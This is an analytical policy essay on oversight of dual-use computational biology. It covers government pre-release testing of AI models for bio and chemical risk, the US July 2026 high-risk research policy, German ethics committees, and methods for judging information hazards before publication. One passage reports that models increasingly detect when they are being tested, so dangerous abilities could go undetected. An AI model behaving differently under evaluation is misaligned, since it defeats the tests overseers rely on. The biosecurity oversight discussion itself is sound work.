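The government could prosecute a scientist after publication, but it would rarely succeed against one acting in good faith. Federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to make or use a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends a violent crime or knows that the recipient plans one. A researcher who publishes to improve defences has neither that intent nor that knowledge. Because the author has no duty to submit the paper for review and faces no realistic threat of prosecution, the government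 depends heavily on their willingness to cooperate.

### How treaties and secrecy laws constrain testing

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries from developing, producing or keeping biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. US criminal law applies a similar test to individuals, and exempts protective work and genuine research. Neither bans asking a chatbot about a pathogen or generating a sequence on a computer, because these activities don't produce an agent. The difficulty begins when a team wants to make and test a computer-designed toxin. Ricin is also subject to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which permits small quantities for research under strict controls. A team with permission could therefore run some tests legally, but a government laboratory or an established research programme can prove a peaceful purpose more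 easily than a start-up can.

Governments also have reason to be cautious because a classified effort to find out whether AI can help design pathogens might look like a weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so other countries must judge a secret programme mostly by appearances. A US memorandum of October 2024 acknowledged this risk by requiring agencies planning classified tests of AI models to consider safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for "offensive capability development" (White House, 2024).

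Secrecy law restricts testing AI models on nuclear weapons more than testing them on biology. A company that checks whether its chatbot can explain bomb design may produce Restricted Data, so the memorandum gave nuclear tests to the Department of Energy, which is allowed to handle it. Private testers can write their own biology questions without producing Restricted Data. But if they work with the government on a classified biological test, they may be unable to publish the questions, the results or the reason the questions matter.

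In the memorandum, the government also noted that AI systems can extract previously hidden information from redacted documents, and told defence and intelligence agencies to consider this when deciding what to declassify. Casagrande's experts had raised the same worry about scientific papers.

### What government testers publish and withhold

The US government also produces sensitive findings. CAISI has voluntary agreements with major AI companies to test models before release, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under Biden and took its present name in 2025. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is part of the government's science and technology department.

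The British and American institutes both publish more about results than about methods. In May 2024 the British institute reported that several chatbots had answered more than 600 chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. It kept the questions private and identified the five models only by colours. Later that year the two institutes published joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The American biology tests in those reports drew on LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about laboratory research, so outsiders could try them. But a test of general laboratory skill is only indirect evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

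One reason to keep the more revealing questions private is that they can show an attacker what to ask. Published questions may also end up in the training data of later models, which could then answer them from memory. Because the agreements are voluntary, a company that objects to what a tester discloses can refuse access next time, which gives testers a reason to be tactful. An outsider cannot tell from a short report which of these reasons led testers to leave something out.

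The most important findings may never be made public. Under the 2024 memorandum, the US institute had to share its results with the developer and the national security adviser before a model's release, and send the president a summary of its findings every year. Agencies that ran their own tests had 30 days to pass the results to the institute. If an agency found that a model could significantly endanger public safety, the institute was to be the main contact for telling the developer. The memorandum did not require any of this information to be published.

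A broad conclusion can be useful without the details. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), for which the British institute provides the secretariat, states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. Readers can learn that the companies took this possibility seriously without seeing the test questions. The report also warns that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Readers who see only a pass or a fail cannot judge whether that happened.

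Government scientists can be more open when the experiment itself is harmless, as it was in NIST's tests of redesigned proteins. CSIS wants CAISI to do more work on specialised biological models, including non-commercial ones, with help from the interagency Testing Risks for AI and National Security Taskforce. It also warned that proposed budget cuts threatened the expertise at CAISI and NIST. Steph Guerra, who built up NIST's capacity to test AI models for national security weaknesses after working at OSTP, has already left and now leads research on AI and biology at RAND (2026).

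### The 2024 memorandum and its repeal

The same memorandum, NSM-25, which President Biden signed on 24 October 2024, contained the clearest federal instruction so far on publishing computational biology. It gave the National Science Foundation (NSF) 180 days to "seek to convene" research institutions and scientific publishers to develop voluntary practices for publishing biological and chemical models, datasets and methods that someone could misuse. Other agencies, including the health and defence departments, would help.

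The provision sensibly covered models and data as well as papers, but its requirements were modest. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) says that NSF was to "convene" the group, but the official text required NSF only to try. Publishers could decline to attend, and those who came could choose whether to follow what the group agreed. The provision did not let officials read manuscripts in advance or delay their publication.

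A second provision gave OSTP, NSC staff and the pandemic office 540 days to write guidance on the benefits and risks of in silico biological and chemical research. When that deadline arrived in April 2026, the pandemic office had been empty for most of a year.

Neither task seems to have produced a published result. The 2025 National Academies workshop was close to the meeting the memorandum asked for, though NSF's task may not have prompted it. Such workshops record participants' views but don't commit them to anything.

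The provisions no longer apply, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". Its public text is about getting AI quickly and securely to the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and does not mention biology or scientific publishing. It also calls for a classified annex within 90 days. The annex might deal with biological risks, but journals and universities could not follow any publishing advice in it because they would not be allowed to read it.

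The publishing provision probably disappeared because it was part of a memorandum that the administration disliked for other reasons. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) criticises the old memorandum for "ideological mandates" and for making the armed forces dependent on single suppliers, neither of which concerns journals. If that is why the provision was dropped, a future version might meet little opposition, but someone in government would have to decide to revive it.

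The July 2026 policy on high-risk research brings back part of the earlier work on in silico research in another form. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that, under the policy, OSTP will convene an interagency group to monitor advances where AI meets biology, including in silico research. The group could become the contact that researchers lack, but as Nextgov describes it, its job is to follow the field, and it has no stated duty to advise authors or work with publishers.

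### How the United Kingdom compares

British ministers also rely mostly on persuasion, but the law leaves them somewhat more room to act. These are the closest equivalents in the two countries:

| Power | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Official secrecy | Classification covers information that the government owns, controls or commissioned | The Official Secrets Act 1989 mainly covers officials, contractors and people who receive leaked official information |
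| Export controls | Published information is exempt | Public information is exempt, and ministers may restrict ordinary scientific communication only as far as necessary |
| Patents | Secrecy orders on national security grounds | Secrecy orders on grounds of national security or public safety |
| Court orders | A heavy presumption against them | Judges must weigh free expression and usually need to think the applicant likely to win at trial |
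| Dangerous information | Teaching weapon-making is a crime if the teacher intends or knows of a planned violent crime | Collecting information useful to terrorists is a crime without a reasonable excuse, which academic research can provide |

A privately funded British team with a computational result would still have no general duty to show it to the government, but it would have less legal protection than an American team. A British judge could grant an order on weaker grounds than an American judge could, and the researchers might have to explain under British terrorism law why they hold the information, though academic research is an accepted reason.

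The UK, unlike the United States, has a standing advice service for the news media, called the Defence and Security Media Advisory system. Editors can ask its permanent secretary whether a story would harm national security, and they remain free to ignore the answer. The service deals mainly with military and intelligence matters, and few biologists would think of calling it. But a government could use the same model to give scientists confidential advice before publication, through a known office rather than personal contacts, and without any power to censor.

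The UK also has a published national plan for biological security, the Biological Security Strategy of 2023. The Council on Strategic Risks, an American research institute, called it an important step that would need "sustained attention on implementation", according to Homeland Security Newswire. The AI Security Institute is the obvious British office to approach with a finding about a chatbot, because it has specialists in biological misuse and already works with AI companies. A scientist with a finding about DNA screening or a downloadable biological model has no equally obvious office to approach.

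## What do research rules require of scientists and their institutions?

The United States regulates dangerous biology research mainly through conditions that scientists and their institutions accept when they take federal funds for life-sciences research. The latest conditions, from July 2026, set detailed rules for making dangerous organisms but place few limits on designing them with a computer.

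### The 2024 policy and the order that ended it

In May 2024 the White House combined its rules on dual-use research and on potential pandemic pathogens into one policy. Category 1 covered research that might produce certain harmful effects in listed agents, and Category 2 covered research that might make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. According to University of Georgia guidance, the Category 1 list included toxins and pathogens already under federal control, along with pathogens from NIH's two highest risk groups.

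Computational research fell outside both categories. The policy encouraged institutions to oversee computer models that could directly help someone design a pandemic pathogen or a new toxin, but did not require them to.

Institutions had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy, which NIH planned to apply from 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)* explains that the order paused research that could make a natural pathogen or toxin more dangerous. The order gave OSTP and the national security adviser 120 days to work out a new policy with the funding agencies. It called for independent oversight, audits and penalties, whereas the 2024 policy had relied heavily on institutions to oversee themselves. The deadline was 2 September 2025, but the new policy is dated more than ten months later.

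Many scientists had to stop work in the meantime. On 18 June 2025, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025) how it would terminate or suspend the research in question. According to a University of Maine compliance page, NIH gave grant holders until 30 June to search their own projects, including unfunded collaborations, for dangerous work that it had missed. That left large universities only twelve days to check every biology project on campus.

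### What the July 2026 policy covers

The current rules are in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July. It replaces the 2024 policy and three earlier ones. Dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research is work with a biological agent that could have "significant negative societal consequences" and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

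- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research anywhere in the world. They may fund "potential" DGOF research, which could lead to one of the outcomes that define DGOF research, but only after a review meant to keep it from becoming DGOF research.

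The policy has no master list of pathogens, which suits AI-designed biology. A new virus with no name and no close relative on any list is covered as soon as someone proposes to make it, if its likely effects are severe enough. The definition would also have covered the bird flu experiments of 2011, and both teams would probably have lost their NIH funding before writing a manuscript.

The drawback is that someone has to predict the effects. An outcome counts as potential if scientists with relevant expertise would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they think it possible and highly unlikely. Experts can apply that test to a familiar virus, but they may have little basis for any estimate about an untested AI design. Ron Fouchier's team did not foresee its own result even with a well-studied flu virus.

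### The chain of review

Review starts with the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project. Before applying for federal money, investigators must decide whether the proposed work is DGOF or potential DGOF research and confirm their answer in writing. They must consider informational and technological risks as well as biological ones. If the work may fall into either category, the investigator and the institution complete an initial risk-benefit analysis before submitting the proposal.

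The investigator works with an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five members who know enough life science to judge such research and have no conflict of interest. The policy encourages institutions to include local residents and members of their existing biosafety committee, but does not require anyone with expertise in AI or security. A separate official, the institutional contact, certifies that each application is accurate. If an agency is considering the proposal, the committee and the investigator write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must show how the team will avoid doing DGOF research, so a plan for doing it safely is not enough.

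The funding agency then checks the scientist's answer and sends potential DGOF proposals to a single independent third-party body that reviews them for the whole government. The body should give its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the documents, where feasible. Each year, it can also audit up to a quarter of the proposals for which scientists answered "no". Its members must together have expertise in fields from microbiology to law enforcement, and intelligence agencies must have a chance to share what they know. A university scientist's project can therefore be compared with intelligence, which the Paraphrase team could arrange only through personal contacts.

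The body is independent only in a limited sense, because the agencies whose grants it reviews also set it up, and its members include government officials. The list of required expertise includes cybersecurity but not AI or computational biology, though the body can add fields. According to CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, the funding agency remains responsible for the final decision.

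Agency heads must consult the national security adviser and OSTP's director before requesting an expedited review, which should take no more than 30 days. They can request one only if the potential benefits exceed the risks and the research either responds to a declared health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security. The adviser also receives annual reports from the funding agencies on the projects reviewed and on any risky work with other funding that institutions have reported. These reports could give the NSC a regular view of the field, but because they are annual and describe projects, they are of little use for urgent decisions about what to cut from a manuscript.

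Duties continue after the grant begins. The institutional committee checks at least once a year that the team is following its plan. If the work may have become DGOF research, the investigator must stop at once and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. This requirement deals with unexpected results better than a review of proposals can, provided that the scientist recognises and reports them.

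The penalties give scientists a strong reason to report. An institution or individual that breaks the rules can lose current funding and be barred from federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Grants must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a law-firm analysis, warns that false certifications could therefore lead to liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover several times its losses. Honest scientists may report anything doubtful, which would protect them but could overwhelm the review body, or they may avoid doubtful subjects altogether.

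### What scientists must do about publication

The provisions on publication are much weaker than those on experiments. The one most likely to bind scientists is a possible safeguard in the risk mitigation plan, "disclosure to journal publishers ahead of manuscript submission". The team has to follow the plan once it is part of the grant conditions. The policy does not specify what the team would disclose or how the journal should respond. Presumably the editor would learn that a sensitive paper was coming and have time to find reviewers who understood security.

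Institutions have a broader duty to avoid releasing information "compromising national security". The policy provides no test or procedure for judging this and names no official to decide. University lawyers could read the duty as requiring someone to check every sensitive paper, or only as a reminder to protect classified or confidential material. The narrower reading fits better with NSDD-189, a 1985 directive that makes classification the way to control federally funded fundamental research. The new policy does not mention that directive, but it operates alongside existing guidance except where it expressly differs. ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, also reads the policy narrowly, telling scientists in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy is not meant to impede their ability to publish basic or applied research.

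Journals receive only suggestions. They "should consider" setting up procedures for potential DGOF papers, and editors "could consider" stricter checks than ordinary peer review. If a journal asks authors to flag such research in a cover letter, they must describe their precautions, any conditions the funder imposed on information, and the status of their institution's review. Authors therefore have to tell the editor about such research only if the journal's procedures or the risk plan require it.

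"Significant negative societal consequences" can include an information hazard, so a committee could count the publication of a method among the harms it weighs. But to meet the DGOF definition, a project must also involve a biological agent and one of the seven outcomes. The policy defines an agent as a microorganism, infectious material, a toxin or a physical component of one of these, so a dangerous computer file alone does not meet the definition, even if it could have such consequences.

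The rules don't require anyone to read the finished manuscript. The institutional committee reviews the risk plan every year, so a paper can be drafted and posted to a preprint server between reviews. The committee could add a manuscript check to the plan so that someone reads the paper before it is posted.

### Three examples of the gap for AI

Purely computational research, expressly including the design of new biological agents, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". An entity of concern is a country, institution or individual that the government has listed as a security risk. The restriction applies to research in a listed country or by a listed party outside the United States. The policy sets no date for the first meeting of OSTP's planned monitoring group on AI and biology, and does not require the group to report.

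A company that takes no federal money could find, working wholly on computers, that an AI model can disguise toxins from screening software, roughly as Microsoft did in 2023. It would not have to make an attestation or have a review committee. The policy strongly encourages privately funded institutions to follow its procedures, but only for the kinds of research it defines, which do not include this study. If the company held a federal life-sciences grant, it would have to check all its biological research against those definitions, but the toxin study would still fall outside them. In either case, whether to tell anyone outside the company before publication would be the company's decision, as it was Microsoft's in 2023.

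Suppose a university laboratory with a federal grant trains a model on virus genomes and never handles a virus. The policy's definition of life-sciences research includes bioinformatics, so the university must evaluate the project and the investigator must attest to the result. The investigator can truthfully attest that the project is not DGOF research, because it involves no biological agent. An auditor who later selected the form would check whether that answer was correct, and would find that it was, even if the model were dangerous. The laboratory could post the model weights online immediately. The only obstacle in the policy is the university's vague duty to avoid compromising national security.

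For computational research, the policy depends on who does the work and where, and hardly at all on what the model can do. If a foreign partner did part of the work in a listed country, federal agencies could not fund it, even if the model were harmless.

The third team has a federal grant application in progress and wants to build an agent that an AI model designed, so the policy applies in full. If the agent meets the DGOF definition, it cannot receive federal money. If it might meet it, the proposal goes through the institutional committee and the government-wide body, and the team could have to contact a journal before submitting a paper. Even the AI-designed bacteriophages could need some thought, because the definition of an agent, read literally, covers anything that can harm a living organism, and bacteria are living organisms. The phages should still pass easily, because viruses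 that infect only laboratory bacteria seem unlikely to seriously harm society.

Splitting up a project makes these rules easier to avoid. A funded university could design a biological agent on a computer and publish the design, and an unconnected private laboratory could then build it without having to submit an attestation.

Pre-publication review is most useful when a computational result is itself a way around DNA screening, or when a released model helps people who will never apply for a grant. The policy requires no such review in either case. The argument for leaving computational work alone is weaker in these cases, but it is otherwise reasonable. A design may well fail in the laboratory, computational biology is an enormous field, and someone still has to make the agent before it can infect anyone. On this view, it is better to control the making of DNA. In June 2026, technology executives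 and scientists, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, asked Congress to make screening of synthetic DNA orders mandatory, Nextgov reports.

The drafters acknowledge that stopping all DGOF research in the United States would take new legislation. They leave privately funded work to an interagency working group that will explore further measures. The group's subject is research with DGOF potential, so it may not take up a computer-only study.

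### Which deadlines have agencies met?

All three deadlines run from 20 July 2026.

| Deadline | What was or is due | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 (90 days) | The government-wide review body | Unclear whether it exists |
| 17 November 2026 (120 days) | Agency guidance and the list of entities of concern | Unclear whether agencies have finished either |
| 16 January 2027 (180 days) | Institutional committees, contacts and training; new grant terms | Not yet due |

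Public evidence on the first two dates is limited. A 17 November newsletter from the law firm Jones Day (2026) summarises the policy without mentioning agency guidance, but the one-paragraph summary might have left it out. The list of entities of concern is even harder to check, because officials have to publish it only "as appropriate". A computational biologist with colleagues abroad may therefore be unable to tell whether the one restriction on their kind of work applies to them.

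The policy also gives conflicting deadlines for the guidance, 180 days in its opening section and 120 days in the section on implementation. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, uses 120 days. An agency that missed that deadline could point to the later one. If it took the full 180 days, universities would receive their instructions in the same week that their own committees were due.

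CITI Program found another inconsistency. One section requires a review committee only at institutions that propose or support federally funded research with DGOF potential, while another requires one at every institution with any federal life-sciences funding. A small college whose only federal life-sciences funding is for studying plant growth would have to recruit five experts under the second section but not the first.

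NIH will process suspended projects only when both the agency guidance and the review body are in place, so a delay in either prolongs the wait for scientists whose work has already stopped. Some of these projects have been on hold since mid-2025, and the new body could face a long queue as soon as it opens.

Universities may also have to reorganise their older committees. In August 2026, NIH proposed a separate biosafety policy covering all biohazards (*Request for Comment*, 2026), which would strengthen the institutional biosafety committees that already review laboratory safety. The comment period closed on 19 October. Many of the same people might serve on both committees.

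### Scientists and biosecurity experts respond

NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, welcomed the policy's "comprehensive, risk-based framework". In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) also asked scientists to weigh the benefits and risks of every experiment, even those that didn't meet a high-risk definition. That request would cover a computer-only study, though nothing enforces it.

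Scientists mainly object that the policy is too broad. The American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down the research the policy defines would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that he wanted investment in safe facilities and training instead. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members. The policy only partly answers her second question. It lists the fields that members must cover and requires their names, but leaves the selection to the agencies.

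Other critics want stronger oversight. In a New York Times essay of August 2026, the molecular biologist Alina Chan called for binding rules, enforced by a body independent of both the scientists and their funders. This account of her essay comes from *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*, an article in The Defender, a campaigning outlet that favours tighter control. An independent regulator could cover private laboratories, which grant conditions cannot, but Congress would have to create it. Bills for independent federal review or a funding ban were already before Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*.

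Researchers at RAND accept the policy's definition but want agencies to turn it into objective criteria. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) proposes a transparent method that both human experts and AI systems could use to assess proposals. This would help with the definition's worst weakness, which is that two university committees could now read the same proposal and reach opposite conclusions in good faith. However, clear criteria can be gamed, and they will be least reliable for designs unlike any that experts have assessed before.

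Outsiders will need a way to see how the reviewers apply whatever criteria they adopt. Six months before the policy appeared, the congressional watchdog GAO recommended in *High Risk Research* (2026) that the health department publish more about how it assesses and reduces research risks. The new review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, with sensitive details left out. The report should give other scientists a rough idea of what the reviewers consider acceptable, as long as it explains the reasons for the decisions as well as counting them.

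Most of this argument concerns laboratory work on pathogens. Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey addressed AI more directly in *Nature*. They proposed that policies on dual-use research should reflect the risks of new technologies, including AI, while recognising the benefits of modifying viruses. Homeland Security Newswire listed their article in November 2026, four months after the US government chose to monitor AI and mostly leave computational research alone.

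### Germany's university committees

Germany faced the same question after the bird flu dispute and chose a mostly advisory system. In 2014 the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, proposed a law requiring scientists to consult a national commission before starting dual-use research of concern. Parliament did not pass such a law. The German Research Foundation, the main funder of university research, and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, wanted scientists to regulate themselves instead. They published joint recommendations that year and set up a joint committee to help universities and research institutes create local ethics committees for security-relevant research, known by the German initials KEF. More than a hundred institutions now have a KEF or at least a named contact.

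A scientist who sees a serious risk of misuse can ask the committee for an opinion before or during a project, or when the results are ready to publish. Its members usually come from several disciplines, including law or ethics as well as science. The committee may suggest changes to the work or to how the team shares it. Under the recommendations, a scientist may sometimes have to delay or give up publication. The committee's opinion does not normally bind the scientist, but it can matter when the scientist applies for funding, because the German Research Foundation expects applicants to address serious risks of misuse and may want to see the opinion.

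The German definition is better suited to AI. It covers research in any field that is likely to produce knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misuse to cause serious harm. Knowledge alone is enough, so a university committee could discuss the computer-only virus model, which the American system does not review. The committee could also advise on whether to release the weights, the most important decision for such a model. The German system also wouldn't cover a private company unless it chose to join or worked with a university.

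The process is weak because it usually relies on the scientist to start it. Someone who does not notice a risk, or would prefer not to hear about it, may never ask for a review. A committee that sees one case every few years also gains little experience, and little public evidence shows how often these committees have changed what scientists published. The American system is clearly stronger for funded plans to build a dangerous virus, because an agency can refuse to pay.

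American universities could adopt the German remit without waiting for the federal government. The July 2026 policy sets minimum duties for the new review committees and does not stop universities from adding more. Many universities will need a committee by January 2027, and they could let it advise on models, datasets and manuscripts that the federal definitions leave out. They would have to add at least one member who understands AI, which the federal rules do not require.

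## How do reviewers judge whether a detail is too dangerous to publish?

An American university that lets its new committee look at models and manuscripts will find no official method for judging them. Philosophers, biosecurity researchers and RAND have all written guidance, however, and a reviewer can turn it into five questions to ask about each detail in a paper, dataset or model:

1. Who might misuse it?
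2. What would it let them do?
3. How much of that could they already do with public information?
4. How much would it help the people who defend against the same harm?
5. What is the mildest restriction that would deal with the danger?

### From a feared actor to a remedy

How dangerous a detail is depends partly on who might use it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, note that even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons helps only an organisation with something like a state's resources, whereas one person can exploit a flaw in banking software. The number and skill of possible attackers also matter. If reviewers are worried about a few highly skilled groups, publishing something easy to discover adds little risk, because those groups probably know it already. If they are worried about many unskilled people, the same insight may be a step that most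 of those people would never have managed alone.

It helps reviewers to know how a detail could cause harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes six ways, three of which come up most often in biosecurity. Specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, can be a data hazard. A general idea can be an idea hazard even without the details, because a capable developer can work those out, sometimes with only proof that the thing is possible. Drawing attention to a danger can be an attention hazard even when the facts are already public. The other three hazards come from giving people a template to imitate, revealing something about the sender, and presenting a subject so vividly that it provokes a harmful reaction.

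These distinctions affect the choice of remedy. Deleting a sequence addresses a data hazard but not an idea hazard if readers can tell from the paper's title that the method works. Bostrom also warns that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt at suppression may infer that the secret is valuable. His typology helps reviewers find hazards, but he did not try to measure their severity or weigh them against the benefits of publishing.

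Lewis and colleagues give more guidance on comparing a detail with public information. They treat a dangerous project as a puzzle, in which one piece is less hazardous when many others are missing. The worst piece to release is the one that is hardest to find, which may be a practical technique instead of an experimental result. Information is also more hazardous if it can replace something attackers lack, such as money or skill. The hazard can change with time. Publishing a genome became riskier once laboratories could build some viruses from their sequences, so reviewers should consider what will soon be cheap as well as what is possible now.

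A case from 2013 shows why reviewers need to ask separately how publishing a detail would help defenders. Researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They asked to publish without its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because nobody had developed an antitoxin. Withholding the sequence also limited the number of laboratories that could work on one. When other laboratories obtained strains of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The toxin was less dangerous than it had seemed, and withholding the sequence had made that harder to discover.

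Lewis and colleagues thought the worst outcome in that case was a new weapon of terror, not a global catastrophe, and that the benefits of at least limited disclosure might outweigh the risks. They were more worried about a 2001 paper from Australia, in which a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Someone might use the same approach to make smallpox resistant to its vaccine. The potential harm was far greater and the paper supplied more of the knowledge an attacker would need, so the arguments for publishing had to be stronger. Experts who defended the paper said it had shown that a vaccine alone would not be enough, and had prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

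Lewis and colleagues recommend whichever form of disclosure most disadvantages attackers relative to defenders. This is often a mild restriction, because stricter ones also hurt defenders. Coordinated disclosure and the IBBIS tiers both work this way. A reviewer can start from full publication and add a restriction only where a detail needs it.

### RAND's scoring scheme

Two committees could answer the five questions carefully and still disagree. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) presents a scoring scheme meant to make such decisions more consistent. It was designed for RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats and must decide how to handle its own findings. The scheme applies to information alone, so it can cover an AI study that involves no pathogen.

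The lead researcher first completes a ten-question form with the project proposal, usually in under half an hour. If the project goes ahead, the team completes a second form, with 16 questions, within eight weeks of starting and no later than the midpoint. It repeats both forms at the end, before publication, to catch hazards that nobody foresaw. The scores come from the second form, in five steps:

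1. The team scores four questions about the likelihood of misuse from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly"), and four about its consequences from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).
2. It averages each set of four.
3. It converts the two averages into "anchored" scores, which fit the matrix.
4. It finds the two scores on a five-by-five matrix, which gives one of four risk groups.
5. It looks up the recommended action for that group.

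| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restriction |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without hazardous material such as the method or sensitive datasets |
| High | Proceed, but share results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

In the paper's example, a study scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for impact. That puts it in the intermediate group, so the team should publish its results without the method or sensitive data. The score is the main consideration, but the centre's leaders also read the team's written answers, including a section on benefits, and can call in a review board of internal and outside experts. The board only advises the leaders, who make the decision.

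The scheme's greatest advantage is probably that it makes people explain themselves at fixed points in a project. Its scores are less reliable than they look. The likelihood scale reduces the seven probability ranges in a US intelligence directive to five by merging the two lowest and the two highest. The two lowest ranges together reach 20 per cent, so a team could give the same score of 1 to a remote possibility and to a one-in-six chance.

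Atanda and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing Louis Anthony Cox's critique of risk matrices. They note that the lowest probability category can include both 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent. If the harm were a million deaths, the expected toll would be 100 at the first probability and 10,000 at the second. The matrix is therefore least reliable for unlikely but very severe events, which are the ones biosecurity reviewers worry about most. Atanda and colleagues advise reviewers to take special care with these events, and perhaps to calculate the expected harm directly.

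Averaging can also hide a catastrophic answer. Consequence scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1 average 2, the same as four scores of 2, so the 5 could be missed unless it is caught in the anchoring step or by an alert reader. The consequence questions also ask how well anyone could prevent, detect or trace misuse. The authors accept that a research team may lack the expertise to judge this, and allow "I don't know" as an answer.

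### What the scores rest on when nobody can test the danger

Biosecurity reviewers have few records of past incidents to check a risk score against, and they usually cannot make a suspected weapon to see whether it works. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience told the National Academies workshop that this had made the Paraphrase findings hard to judge.

In practice, reviewers base their scores on indirect evidence. They use software predictions of a protein's structure, although NIST's tests revealed limits in these predictions. They also use the history of weapons programmes, which shows which steps people failed at even with money and time, although a chatbot may now help with some of those steps. Most of the remaining evidence is expert opinion.

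Workshop participants made two suggestions for cases where that evidence is too weak. Héctor García Martín of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory proposed running risky experiments in government facilities under strict controls, which would improve predictions about later designs. Another participant said that if experts believed there was a 50 per cent chance that a model had designed something worse than the most dangerous existing viruses, the researchers should stop without building it to test it. Both suggestions are sensible, but for different cases. A test is most worthwhile when the result would change what the team publishes and the experiment could not start an outbreak.

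Lewis and colleagues say that uncertainty should usually make reviewers more cautious, because underestimating a serious hazard does more harm than overestimating it. They add that information that clarifies the hazard is very valuable. These two pieces of advice can conflict. In the botulinum case, the restriction that seemed cautious also kept out the people who could have resolved the uncertainty.

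Reviewers can at least check how accurate their experts are. In structured expert judgement, a method from risk analysis, organisers first ask experts questions with known answers, then give more weight to those who estimate well. This test would expose overconfidence, which an ordinary committee has no way to detect, but an expert who is accurate about known pathogens may still be wrong about a protein that no one has made.

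### When one objection is enough to remove a detail

Diggans observed that opinions in the review of the Paraphrase report varied widely, depending on each reviewer's tolerance for risk. Diggans added that the least risk-tolerant reviewers tended to have outsized influence, because the team kept removing information until everyone was satisfied.

The second effect can be strong. Suppose ten reviewers read a harmless detail, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of objecting to it. The chance that none objects is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so if one objection is enough to remove the detail, it will be removed about 65 per cent of the time. A paper with 20 such details would lose 13 of them on average. With five reviewers, the chance of losing a given detail falls to about 41 per cent. Adding experts to this kind of review makes it more cautious, whether or not it becomes more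 accurate.

If a majority of the ten reviewers had to object before a detail was removed, they would almost never remove a harmless one. But a majority rule is dangerous when a detail is hazardous and only a specialist would notice. Suppose each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of recognising such a detail. The table shows how often ten reviewers would remove it under different rules.

| Objections needed | Harmless detail removed | Dangerous detail removed |
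|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 97% |
| 2 | 26% | 85% |
| 3 | 7% | 62% |
| 6 (a majority) | 0.01% | 5% |

With these invented but plausible numbers, requiring two objections prevents more than half of the needless removals and still catches most of the dangerous details. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the harm a detail could do. The fall from 97 to 85 per cent in dangerous details caught would be unacceptable for a missing step towards a pandemic virus, but might be well worth accepting for a table of test results that screening companies need.

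Real reviewers are not independent, and Diggans's first observation suggests that they differ in a consistent way. Suppose one objection is enough to remove a detail, and nine reviewers each object to a harmless detail 5 per cent of the time while a tenth objects half the time. The group will remove it 68 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent without the tenth reviewer. Choosing the reviewers can matter as much as choosing the rule, and an author who picks them can make removal more or less likely.

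Reviewers' judgments also depend on what the organisers ask them to consider. EvolutionaryScale's reviewers agreed fairly easily, perhaps because the company told them to focus on concrete, immediate risks. That instruction reduces speculation but could also exclude a danger that is two years away.

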